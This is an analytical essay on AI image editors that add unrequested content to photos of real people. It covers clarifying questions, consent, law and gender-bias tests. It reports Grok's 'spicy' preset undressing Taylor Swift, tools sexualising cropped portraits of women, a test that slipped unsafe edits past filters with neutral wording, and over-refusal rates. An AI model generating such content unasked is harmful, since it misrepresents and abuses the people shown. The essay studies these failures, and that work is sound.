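Photoshop's three variations may all share a fault, so they don't quite offer the choice that supporters have in mind. An editor could instead generate 20 fills, sort them by coverage or type of garment, and show one of each kind. Even if only 10% of fills are plain, a batch of 20 has about an 88% chance of containing at least one. Options also suit users who couldn't describe a neckline but would recognise the right one. But unlike asking a question in words, offering a revealing option means the tool has to make that picture of a real person first, and the user can save it.

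A blank region is the least convenient result, but it shows the user that something is missing. With a vague request, the editor can make the uncontroversial changes and report what it left undone. If a user asks for a professional headshot, it could tidy the background and report that it didn't change the clothes. Mao and colleagues' editor did nothing in response to "look better" and gave no explanation. This protects the person in the picture but leaves the user unsure whether the tool has failed.

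### How much a request leaves open

*Editor's Choice* expresses editing degrees of freedom, the range of valid readings of a request, as a formula:

editing degrees of freedom ∝ |K(p | I)|

Here I is the picture, p is the request, and K is the set of visibly different edits that would satisfy the request for that picture. The bars give the size of the set. For "Turn the toy green", the set contains about one edit, if small differences in shade don't count. The set is large for a request to make a dog look as if it has been on a long, rainy trip, since the editor could wet the fur, add an umbrella or move the dog to a bathtub. An edit counts as abstract if most people would not pick the same things to change, or would not expect the same change to them.

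To build the benchmark, the researchers took 1,300 photos from a public collection and had a language model write requests for them in the voices of invented people of different ages and expertise. Each abstract request has an explicit version. For "The heating just broke", it is an instruction to put frost on the window edges and a wool blanket on the sofa. The final test has 470 abstract requests, which the researchers checked by hand.

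Nobody can list every valid edit, so the scoring checks whether the changes that a model chose make sense. A vision-language model first decides, from the original picture and the request alone, which things should change, which may change and which should stay. It then compares the edited picture with that list and gives a score from 1 to 10. These scores had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings, so they are a rough guide to a single picture but more useful as averages. The researchers tested 11 models, two of them with and without a mode that reasons before editing:

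| Model | Access | Mean score on abstract requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | closed | 9.52 |
| GPT-Image | closed | 9.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 9.27 |
| Seed-Dream | closed | 9.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | closed | 8.67 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | open | 7.48 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | open | 7.26 |
| Step1X, with reasoning | open | 6.90 |
| Step1X | open | 6.55 |
| Bagel, with reasoning | open | 5.80 |
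| HiDream-E1 | open | 5.38 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | open | 5.10 |
| Bagel | open | 4.45 |

The closed models mostly erred by changing too much, and the open models by changing too little. A high score means the model chose a sensible reading of the request, which may not be the one the user had in mind. The test also can't score a model that replies with a question, because there would be no picture.

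Other work on editing shows the same tendency. *An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) uses only explicit, feasible requests because the correct output for an ambiguous one is hard to define. *EditThinker* (2025) describes a system that judges an edit and rewrites the request if the edit fails. If the request was vague, the system is instructed to "add specific descriptors", so it writes its own guess into the new request.

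A few projects reward asking. *DeskCraft* (2026) tests software agents on desktop programs, including the image editor GIMP. In one case the user wants "an annotated camera explainer", and the agent is supposed to ask what that involves before it edits the photo. *CLARA* (2026) takes a photo and a request such as "tidy the desk up", then holds a short conversation before it generates a picture. Its test scenes are two desks and a dinner table, so they don't cover edits where a wrong guess could embarrass someone.

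That difference matters because editing degrees of freedom don't measure how much harm a wrong fill could do. A strip of lawn below a portrait can be filled in thousands of valid ways, and hardly anyone would object to any of them. A band of fabric at the top of a tightly cropped face may have only two readings, a headband or a headscarf, but choosing the wrong one can misrepresent a woman's religion.

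### Teaching an assistant to ask

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions before it requests a picture. They took 479 detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details and hid one to 15 of them. A language model then turned the remaining details into a short request, like one from a user who had left things out.

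The assistant then questioned a simulated user, another language model that had the full description and was told to answer only what the assistant asked. Afterwards the assistant wrote a description for an image generator, and the reward was the share of the hidden details that a third model found in it. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average, so including a detail that any attempt could have guessed gave no advantage.

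During training, the model could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. With that limit and a patient simulated user, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained model. Without questions, both models recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guessing. When some simulated users lost patience and stopped answering, the trained model still recovered 69.1%.

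The assistant was less good at judging when to stop asking questions. In another test, it could choose how many to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details. The trained versions asked too few and recovered between 7 and 13 percentage points fewer of the details than under the fixed limit.

M R and colleagues also ran 456 rounds with 76 people. Each participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request that would recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds rather than 534. The final pictures were also closer to the photograph. The conversation raised a standard similarity score, on which a perfect match is 1, by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one. However, the trained assistant's questions were about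 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more each time.

These experiments concerned new images, and their results apply only partly to editing. They show that a model can learn to ask useful questions from simulated conversations, and that skill doesn't seem specific to new images. An editing tool should also need to ask fewer questions, because most of the answers are already in the original picture. But the participants could see the target photograph throughout and the simulated user had the full description, while whoever expanded Laraki's square crop had neither.

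The reward is also a poor fit for pictures of real people because it gave every hidden detail equal weight. M R and colleagues tried weighting the details by their importance to the picture, which made almost no difference to the results. An image editor would need weights that also reflect harm to the person shown.

### When a question is worth its cost

M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the improvement that its answer is expected to bring. In terms of losses,

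value of a question = expected loss of the best guess now − expected loss of the best guess after the answer.

If the user's answer fully resolves the ambiguity, the last term is zero. The editor should then ask whenever the expected loss from its best guess is greater than the time and patience the question takes from the user. In the two invented examples that follow, every question takes 0.5 units.

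The first is a portrait that ends at mid-chest and shows a buttoned shirt. Continuing the shirt has an expected loss of 0.3 from errors such as a missing pocket. This is less than 0.5, so the editor should go ahead without asking.

In the second case, fabric at the edge of the frame may or may not be part of a head covering that continues outside it. The two readings are equally likely, and choosing the wrong one carries a loss of 20. Guessing therefore has an expected loss of 0.5 × 20 = 10, compared with 0.5 for asking, so the editor should ask. Guessing would be better only if the editor were more than 97.5% sure of one reading, since 0.025 × 20 = 0.5.

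Most of the 20 units of loss fall on the woman in the picture rather than the user, an imbalance that also supports a plain fill. If the calculation included only the user's loss, perhaps 1 unit, the expected loss would be 0.5 and the question would barely be worth asking.

The probabilities are a weaker point, because they come from the model whose guesses are in doubt. Suppose its training data included few women in headscarves, and it estimates a 1% chance that a given woman wears one. The expected loss of leaving her head uncovered then appears to be 0.2, so the editor doesn't ask. The rule therefore works worst for the people least represented in the training data. A developer could correct for this by listing features, such as head coverings and how much of the body the clothes cover, and having the editor treat the possible readings of each as equally likely unless the picture shows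 otherwise. The editor would then ask more questions, some of them unnecessary.

Unnecessary questions waste time. If each question takes 15 seconds, a picture editor who makes 60 edits a day would lose 15 minutes to a tool that always asked, but only a minute and a half to one that asked only on every tenth edit. Habit is probably the bigger danger, because someone who has dismissed 50 pointless questions is likely to dismiss the next one too, even if it concerns a stranger's clothes. A program that resizes a thousand staff portraits overnight has nobody to ask, so it would need to leave the doubtful ones unfinished for a person to review in the morning.

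Users can answer without typing if the tool offers two buttons or lets them draw where a sleeve ends. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company added "markup-guided editing" to its image models in November 2026.

### What OpenAI's guidelines say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from the February 2025 version: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The guideline had the lowest level of authority in the Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. Its example was an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop."

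The current version of the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, puts more weight on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well where their instructions give no guidance. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. It also reports that care, one of the five values, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. On a natural reading, that includes the person in a photo as well as the person editing it.

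This guidance is general, so applying it to a cropped portrait takes some interpretation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new complaint was that many of its examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

There is evidence that context can replace some questions, though it could not have supplied the missing half of Laraki's shirt. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with pictures on Korean websites, many of them as vague as "How do I remove this?" They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each question to include the missing information, using the original question, the picture and web searches, and people corrected the results. The explicit versions raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to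 57.6%, and that of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Clearer questions therefore helped, but because GPT-5.1 wrote them from those sources, a capable model could have worked out much of the missing information without asking the user.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep questions rare. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* promoted GPT-5.4 in March 2026 as delivering what users asked for "with less back and forth". The same entry describes a compromise in which the model can show its plan at the start and the user can correct it while the model works. An image editor could do this with a line such as "I'll continue the shirt to the waist, buttoned." A user who knows that the shirt was a dress could then object, while a user in a hurry could ignore the line.

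### What the user can't settle

Asking the user assumes that the user knows the answer and cares about getting it right. The person who expanded Laraki's cropped photo could have said that a buttoned blouse would be best, but probably could not have said that hers had pockets. If the tool had asked Smith's boyfriend whether to whiten her teeth, he might have said yes. His answer would have shown what he wanted, but not what Smith looks like or whether she minded.

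The wording of the question makes some difference. "What would you like her to wear?" invites the user to dress a real woman as they please, while "What was she wearing?" asks for a fact and makes it easier to admit ignorance. The question should come with an "I don't know" button. In the head-covering example, if a share u of users know the answer and the rest say that they don't, asking reduces the expected loss by 10 × u, which outweighs the burden of the question even if only slightly more than one user in 20 knows. But the editor must still guess for everyone else, and its best guess still has an expected loss of 10. Leaving the region blank would usually cause a far smaller loss for the user.

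Users may also answer the tool's question when they don't know the answer. The picture is then no more accurate than the tool's own guess, but the developer can point to the user's approval if someone complains. Adobe pointed to human approval in the Purcell case, even though the software had not asked about her clothes.

The most useful question about a cropped photo is often whether the user can upload the original, which existed for both Laraki and Purcell. The editor can then restore the real pixels without relying on anyone's memory of what people wore. This doesn't work if the camera never captured the missing part, or if the user found the crop online and can't trace its source.

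If the editor has to invent something, it can mark the invented region. This is more informative than a general AI label because a viewer can see, for example, that the face is real and the midriff is not. Photoshop's separate layer already records the boundary, but an exported JPEG has no layers. A tool could store the outline with the file or make it visible with a tint or fine hatching. Painting restorers use a similar technique called tratteggio, filling damaged areas with thin lines that blend in from a distance but are visible up close.

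Visible marking would suit a newspaper archive better than a conference poster, because few designers would accept a hatched torso there. An outline stored with the file is lost when someone takes a screenshot. Marking also corrects only the false belief that the picture shows what the camera recorded. Viewers who knew that software had generated Purcell's midriff could still have used the picture to abuse her.

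Laraki could have told the organisers how her shirt buttoned and whether she would accept an invented one. The user of an expansion tool can only guess whether the person in the picture would accept invented clothing, unless they ask that person.

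## The view that the person in the picture sets the limits

According to this view, an editor may not add certain things to a picture of a real person unless that person has agreed. A vague request from the user never counts as permission, because only the person in the picture can consent. Sexual content is the clearest case, though supporters could include other things people want to control about themselves, such as signs of a religion or the shape of their body.

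This view is stricter than one that weighs one mistake against another. If wrongly generating revealing clothes is 50 times as bad as wrongly generating plain ones, then by that weighing an editor that is 99% sure a woman in a holiday photo was wearing a bikini should generate the bikini. A supporter of consent would still object if the photo stops at her neck, because she may have shared that crop because it shows only her face, and an accurate guess about someone's body can be as intrusive as a wrong one.

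A rule that required consent for every edit would be unworkable. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) came close to such a rule by telling users not to edit pictures of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Read literally, that forbids brightening a group photo until everyone in it agrees, and it forbids ever repairing a portrait of a dead grandmother, since she can't consent. A more workable rule would require consent only for what the edit adds. The model in a swimwear catalogue has already agreed to be shown in swimwear. Laraki sent the conference organisers a portrait for publicity, which plausibly implies consent to cropping it but not to adding underwear.

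### Grok Imagine and the "spicy" preset

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool that makes pictures from text and turns them into short videos. The journalist Jess Weatherbed described her first attempt to use it in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She asked for "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" (Coachella is a music festival in California) and received more than 30 pictures, several of which showed Swift in revealing clothes.

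Weatherbed opened an image in which Swift wore a silver skirt and halter top, and chose to turn it into a video. The app offered four presets: custom, normal, fun and spicy. She selected "spicy" and confirmed her birth year. The generated video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing in a thong before a mostly indifferent crowd.

The preset did not always have this effect. With some of the other pictures, Swift only swayed or gestured at her clothes, although several videos showed her with most of them removed. When Weatherbed asked the image generator outright for nude pictures, it returned blank squares. She could also select "spicy" for pictures of children, but the preset added only ordinary movement. BBC News could not independently verify the videos, but its article *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos* noted that Gizmodo had obtained similar ones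 of other famous women.

Weatherbed's first request didn't specify what Swift should wear, so the revealing outfits came from the tool. They are weak evidence that it tends to sexualise women, because pop stars and festival crowds often dress that way.

The "spicy" preset is harder to classify. Weatherbed told BBC News that she "in no way asked it to remove her clothing". But a user who sees "spicy" listed next to "normal", and is asked their age after choosing it, can expect adult content. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* describes the mode as one that removes protections on such content. "Spicy" also fits a striptease better than someone standing still, whereas "make this taller" fits an open blouse as well as a closed one. The preset is therefore a clear request for something suggestive, but it leaves open how far to go, and the tool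 sometimes went as far as toplessness.

For those who think consent sets the limits, it matters little how explicit the request was. Swift had not agreed to be shown dancing suggestively or topless. A more explicit request would have made Weatherbed more responsible for the result, but it would not have made it more acceptable for the tool to produce it.

Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, told BBC News that the result was "not misogyny by accident, it is by design". She also said it showed the misogynistic bias of much AI technology, which is a different charge, because a model can pick up a bias from its training pictures without anyone choosing it. The evidence for a choice is that xAI built the preset and evidently could restrict the tool, since it blocked both written requests for nudity and sexualised videos of children. That doesn't show that anyone at xAI wanted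 Swift undressed, and McGlynn's charge doesn't require it. In an interview with Dazed about a later wave of sexualised pictures, she explained "by design" as meaning that the risk was predictable and the company had chosen to have fewer guardrails than its competitors. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Swift case, *Incident 1165*, has an automatically assigned label of "unintentional". Both the label and McGlynn's charge can be right if the company accepted a foreseeable risk without aiming at this result.

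BBC News and Hawkinson (2025), in *Grok generating AI nudes of Taylor Swift without being prompted, report finds*, both asked xAI for comment, but neither article includes a reply. According to Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025), Musk spent the day promoting the tool. He addressed the general policy in January 2026, writing that Grok should allow upper-body nudity only of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", which would make the Swift video a malfunction.

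The companies have since blamed users. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported that xAI had sued one of them. In November, X's safety team said that people had deliberately bypassed its safeguards. That may be true of many cases, but Weatherbed only picked an option from the app's own menu.

### Explicit requests on X

Most of the later controversy concerns people who explicitly asked for sexualised pictures. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou of Delft University of Technology measured how often Grok produced such pictures. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined the 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image that was still available.

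A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations as cases where the user explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. One person reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations searched. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%. Of the people depicted, 80.9% were feminine-presenting. Nine accounts accounted for about a fifth of the confirmed cases.

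The study contains no evidence on unrequested additions. If a user had asked for a hat and Grok had also unbuttoned the person's blouse, the study would have counted the conversation as a negative. One confirmed request was to open the top two buttons of a shirt, which is close to what the expansion tool did to Laraki's. Two such pictures could look much the same, but Fontana and colleagues would count only the requested one. Their gender figure likewise describes whom users chose to target, not how Grok dresses women when nobody mentions clothes.

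All the conversations took place after X announced restrictions in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the company said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The study shows that these measures didn't end the problem, but it can't show whether they reduced it because it has no comparable figures from before the change.

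### What the providers forbid

When Weatherbed made her video, xAI's rules already banned depicting real people "in a pornographic manner". The company, now part of SpaceX, has since widened the ban. Its new policy, which took effect in August (SpaceXSI, 2026), forbids users to alter images of real people to undress them or otherwise show them in an "intimate or sexual context". It also forbids portraying anyone in a false light.

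OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit non-consensual intimate content. They also prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This second rule is the closest match to Laraki's case because it does not require nudity. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans non-consensual intimate imagery and sexually explicit content, with possible exceptions for artistic, documentary and other purposes. Adobe prohibits pornographic material and explicit nudity, which do not include a bare midriff or a glimpse of a bra.

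These rules are addressed to users, and the person who expanded Laraki's photo wasn't trying to break any of them. If OpenAI's likeness rule had applied to their tool, they might have broken it by accident, since the poster looked authentic enough to make Laraki doubt her own photo. But a rule for users can't prevent a result that the user doesn't intend or notice.

Asking the user about consent doesn't help much either. OpenAI let people upload photos of friends and family to its video tool Sora after attesting that those shown had agreed. Laraki's organisers could have honestly attested to this, because she had agreed to the use of her portrait. But neither she nor they knew what the tool would add.

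Google has a complaints process for people whose likeness someone altered in its Gemini app without their explicit consent. The complainant must be an adult, upload the picture and pass a selfie check. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the picture. Complainants can't use the process to request removal, and it doesn't help someone who never sees the picture. The process may also wrongly penalise the user for an offending detail that the tool added unasked.

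A check on the finished picture is better suited to catching unrequested content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a safety model that examines the written request, any uploaded pictures and the final image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to provoke violations, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. In the sexual category, its main model still presented an unsafe image in 0.52% of cases, compared with 2.07% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant.

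The last of these checks can catch a sexual image whatever the user typed. Many safeguards depend more on the wording, so they have little to detect when someone asks for a taller photo. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a test of image editors published in November 2026, paired unsafe pictures with neutral requests, such as improving the image quality. Gemini blocked 24.2% of these edits and GPT blocked 22.4%, and the paper concluded that the systems respond more to the text than to the picture.

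OpenAI's output check looks for images that violate policy, so it would probably allow a half-open blouse, which is acceptable in many pictures. Without the original photo, neither the check nor a human reviewer can detect that the tool opened the blouse.

### What the law requires

Some definitions of the harm include intent. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) defines sexual deepfakes by the depicted person's lack of consent and by "the deliberate sexualisation of their body against their will". Laraki did not consent to how the poster depicted her but, as far as anyone knows, nobody sexualised her body deliberately. The laws differ in how much intent matters.

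In the United States, the main federal statute is the Take It Down Act of May 2025. As the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains, it created criminal offences for publishing intimate images and new duties for online platforms, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. For AI-made pictures of adults, which the law calls digital forgeries, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it unlawful to "knowingly publish" one online if:

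- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern; and
- the publication is intended to cause harm or does cause harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm.

Because the U.S. Congress wrote "or" into the last condition, a publisher who meant no harm can still commit the offence. The word "knowingly" is a bigger obstacle to prosecution. Someone who posts an expanded portrait without noticing what the tool exposed knows that they are publishing a picture, but may not know that it is an intimate forgery. A court would have to decide whether that is enough. The offence also covers only the publication of intimate images, so it doesn't apply to making one, and it almost certainly doesn't apply to a picture of a bare midriff.

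The test for pictures of children is narrower in one respect. According to the Congressional Research Service, the publisher must intend to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone's sexual desire. An accidental fill would not meet that condition, though other laws on child sexual abuse material might apply.

The platforms' duty to remove intimate images is more useful when an image is made by accident, because the person depicted doesn't have to prove what anybody intended. Once someone notifies the platform, it has 48 hours to remove the image. The duty still depends on platforms acting on the notice. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit, from before the Act, in which X quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement but, after three weeks, had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

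In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies over Grok under consumer protection laws. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading people about safeguards. Oregon also alleges that the companies concealed known defects and that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The cases concern deliberate abuse and remain undecided. But the claims depend on what the companies knew and did, so similar claims could cover a sexualised default that no user wanted, provided the company knew about it.

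British law has been moving from banning the publication of pornographic deepfakes towards banning their creation. When BBC News covered the Swift video, generating one was a crime only if it depicted a child or served as revenge porn. Parliament had passed an amendment, which McGlynn helped draft, to ban generating or requesting any pornographic deepfake without the subject's consent, but it was not yet in force. In January 2026, X cited a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes when it blocked Grok from making them, and the British government claimed vindication, TechSpot reported.

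An offence of creating pornographic images can apply before anyone publishes them, which suits the consent view. It is less clear whether the offence applies when the editor adds pornographic content that the user didn't request. A user who asked only for a taller photo generated the pornography only in the sense of pressing the button, so liability would depend on what the offence requires the user to have known or intended. The offence probably wouldn't cover a merely revealing picture anyway.

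Regulators can examine the product as well as the user. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, told BBC News that services with AI tools capable of generating pornography are subject to British online safety law. It began investigating X in January 2026. In *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects Ofcom to ask why X's restrictions were not part of the original design.

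The European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026. Fontana and colleagues explain that the law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks arising from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks of gender-based violence. If an editor built into such a platform regularly undressed people without being asked to, the risk would come from its design, whatever its users intended. The duty is poorly suited to a single poster made with a program on a designer's computer.

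Privacy law offers another approach. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by WIRED, says that Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily found that xAI may have broken federal law by failing to build in proper safeguards from the start. That finding concerns safeguards rather than accuracy. A duty to keep personal information accurate would partly fit Laraki's complaint, because the blouse was false about her whether or not it was sexual. But the duty would also cover a neatly buttoned blouse without pockets, which she might not have objected to.

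### Public figures, invented people and harmless edits

Critics worry that giving the person depicted a veto would protect the powerful from ridicule. Political cartoonists, for example, don't ask presidents for permission to draw them. Miers (2025) makes a similar complaint in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepting that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm but calling the law "a weapon of mass censorship".

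OpenAI has tried to accommodate both sides. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company did not want to decide who was important enough to count as a public figure. It offered an opt-out list to anyone its models could depict. In October 2025 it went further and paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after complaints from his estate. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), the company acknowledged "strong free speech interests" but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness.

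An opt-out list counts silence as agreement, so it does little for a conference speaker who has never thought about image generators. Supporters of consent have a better answer to the satire objection, at least for content the user didn't request. Satire is deliberate, so someone who wants to mock a politician by putting him in a bikini can ask for the bikini. Whether the tool should comply is a separate dispute. If the user asked only for a wider photo, sexual content added by the tool isn't satire, so a ban on adding it unasked would place almost no restriction on satirists.

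It can also be hard to tell who is real. The people who checked the Delft study's labels sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person, or whether the pictures before and after an edit showed the same person. Musk's distinction between real and imaginary adults requires software to judge whether the person in each picture is real. Grok's versions of Swift looked slightly off, according to Weatherbed, but were still recognisable.

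An editor can avoid most of this difficulty by treating every photorealistic person in an uploaded picture as real. If it mistakes an imaginary woman for a real one, it may give her a plainer blouse than necessary, but the user can ask for something else. Mistaking a real person for an imaginary one could lead it to show them in underwear. The presumption is less convenient for a tool that generates people from scratch, since most of them don't exist, although a request that names Taylor Swift is clearly about a real person.

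The most practical objection is that cautious tools refuse harmless requests. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Gemini blocked 14.0% and GPT 11.5% of benign edits to safe pictures whose themes resembled risky ones. The pictures covered subjects such as violence as well as people's bodies, so these are not refusal rates for ordinary portraits. Refusals can also insult the people they are meant to protect. Jang wrote that OpenAI's model used to reject requests to make someone heavier or their eyes more Asian, which wrongly implied that those features were offensive. Ars Technica noticed that Grok, which had undressed Swift under a preset, seemed to avoid making her look overweight.

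Limiting what the editor adds without being asked requires far fewer refusals, because the editor can still carry out the request by adding different details. *SafeEditor* (2025) tested a related idea on pictures generated from text. Its system tries to repair an unsafe picture and gives up only if the result is still unacceptable after three rounds. It wrongly rejected between 0% and 0.35% of harmless images across three test sets, fewer than the filters it was compared with.

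Refusals are harder to avoid when the user does want the revealing version. A photographer may have a swimwear model's written consent, but the tool can't distinguish the photographer from a stranger who copied the picture from the model's website. Asking about consent doesn't help, since both would say they have it. If the tool accepts that claim from everyone, the consent rule doesn't protect people from users who lie, but if it always rejects the claim, the model can't have her own picture edited as she wishes. A tool could accept confirmation from the model herself, but that takes time and means collecting proof of her identity, which is a lot to ask for an edit as small as showing slightly more of the beach.

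## Do editors sexualise women when nothing of the kind was asked?

The four views rest on different values, but how far they differ in practice depends partly on how often editors sexualise people when the request gives them no reason to. If editors rarely add revealing details, and do so as often for men as for women, a user who checks the result will nearly always find something better to pick. If such details are common for women and rare for men, anyone who relies on the default also relies on a double standard that no user chose. Supporters of consent would object to every case, but they would have a weaker argument for restricting ordinary tools if cases were rare.

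Most of the evidence comes from older models, and only a few tests involved extending a photo.

### Tests on cropped photos

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested iGPT, an experimental OpenAI model that could finish a cropped picture. The model treats a picture as a sequence of pixels and predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Given the top of a portrait, it continues downwards, much as an expand tool does. It learned from ImageNet, a research collection of photos from Flickr and other websites, without using any labels or captions.

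Steed and Caliskan took portraits of five women and five men, cropped them below the neck and had the model complete each one eight times, for 40 completions per gender. A bikini or low-cut top appeared in 21 (52.5%) of the women's completions. Of the men's completions, three (7.5%) were shirtless or had low-cut tops, 17 (42.5%) had suits or other career clothes, and one showed the man holding a gun.

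Steed and Caliskan used computer-generated faces for all ten people to avoid harming real individuals, and the only completions they printed show a man in mostly career clothes. An earlier version of the paper had used real portraits, including one of the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. DesignTAXI mentioned the generated images of her, and according to the headline of MIT Technology Review's *An AI saw a cropped photo of AOC* (2021), the model had completed her photo with a bikini. Testing a tool on real women risks producing the kind of pictures the test is meant to warn about. Invented faces avoid this risk, and little is lost by using them, since the aim is to learn how a tool treats women in general.

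The gap between 52.5% and 7.5% is large, but the test was small. Eight completions of one face have a lot in common, and three of the five women could account for all 21 revealing results. The 52.5% figure also combines bikinis with low-cut tops, which many women wear to work. The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, so necklines must sometimes have been hard to tell apart. However, sharpening did not create the gap, because Steed and Caliskan sampled from the learned distribution without sharpening it.

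They also found very little significant bias when they measured associations in the part of the network that predicts pixels. The completions were still lopsided, which suggests that developers need to check what a model draws as well as its internal associations.

iGPT was a research model, and current editors use different methods and far more training data. The closest follow-up on a commercial product came in February 2024, after the Purcell broadcast, when Crikey tested Photoshop. TV Tonight's *Were AI tools to blame in Nine photo error after all* (2024) identifies the reporter as Cam Wilson. By Crikey's own account, he installed a fresh copy of Photoshop on a new Adobe account and collected photos of three female and three male politicians, all from a similar angle and cropped just below the chest. He extended them downwards with the prompt box empty and looked only at the first three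 options.

| Photo | What Photoshop added |
|---|---|
| Georgie Purcell, in what seems to be Nine's crop | bikini briefs or tiny shorts |
| Pauline Hanson in Parliament | a short dress and bare legs |
| Pauline Hanson's Facebook picture | a bare midriff and sports tights |
| Jacinta Allan's professional headshot | briefs |
| Jacinta Allan in a blouse | trousers |
| Anthony Albanese, Peter Dutton and Adam Bandt in suits | suits every time |
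| Male politicians in T-shirts | jeans or other long trousers every time |

Each of the three women got a revealing lower half at least once, and none of the three men did. If gender made no difference, the chance that the three politicians with revealing results would all be women is 1 in 20. That is suggestive, but Wilson called the test "far from scientific" and noted that the photos still varied a good deal.

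Wilson got no revealing options for men from Photoshop, but his test can't distinguish a tool that never exposes men from one that does so occasionally. Suppose Photoshop had the same rates as iGPT and its options were independent of each other. At least one of three options would then be revealing for 89% of women's photos and 21% of men's. At that rate, three men with one photo each would have about an even chance of getting no revealing options. Wilson tried more than one kind of photo for the men, which lowers that chance.

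Adobe has since changed the models behind Photoshop's fill tools. The closest thing to a repeat is Laraki's informal trial of several expansion tools, but she tested only her own photo, so her results can't be compared with results for men.

### Gender or context

Photoshop may have responded to signs of warm weather and light clothes rather than to the politicians' gender, since Purcell's crop showed a sleeveless white garment and bare arms. A tool that responded only to such clues would give swimming shorts to a man in a vest on a beach, and would give Purcell something more formal if she were wearing a jacket. If Photoshop worked this way, its critics were wrong to attribute the edit to her gender.

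Thomson's point that a tighter crop leaves more for Photoshop to generate supports part of this explanation. But a tight crop alone can't explain the difference between men and women, because Wilson cropped all six politicians at about the same height, and Steed and Caliskan cropped all ten faces below the neck.

Framing affects how much of the picture the default fills. For any given crop, the difference between the genders is

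gap = p(revealing fill | woman, crop) − p(revealing fill | man, crop).

If the crop ends at the hips of someone in a dress or a suit, both probabilities should be close to zero, and so should the gap between them, whatever the model has learned about women. In the iGPT test, where the crop removed nearly all the clothes, the gap was 45 percentage points (52.5% versus 7.5%). Thomson's explanation is therefore compatible with a gendered default. Testing only wide photos could miss such a default, while testing only headshots would overstate how often it affects ordinary edits.

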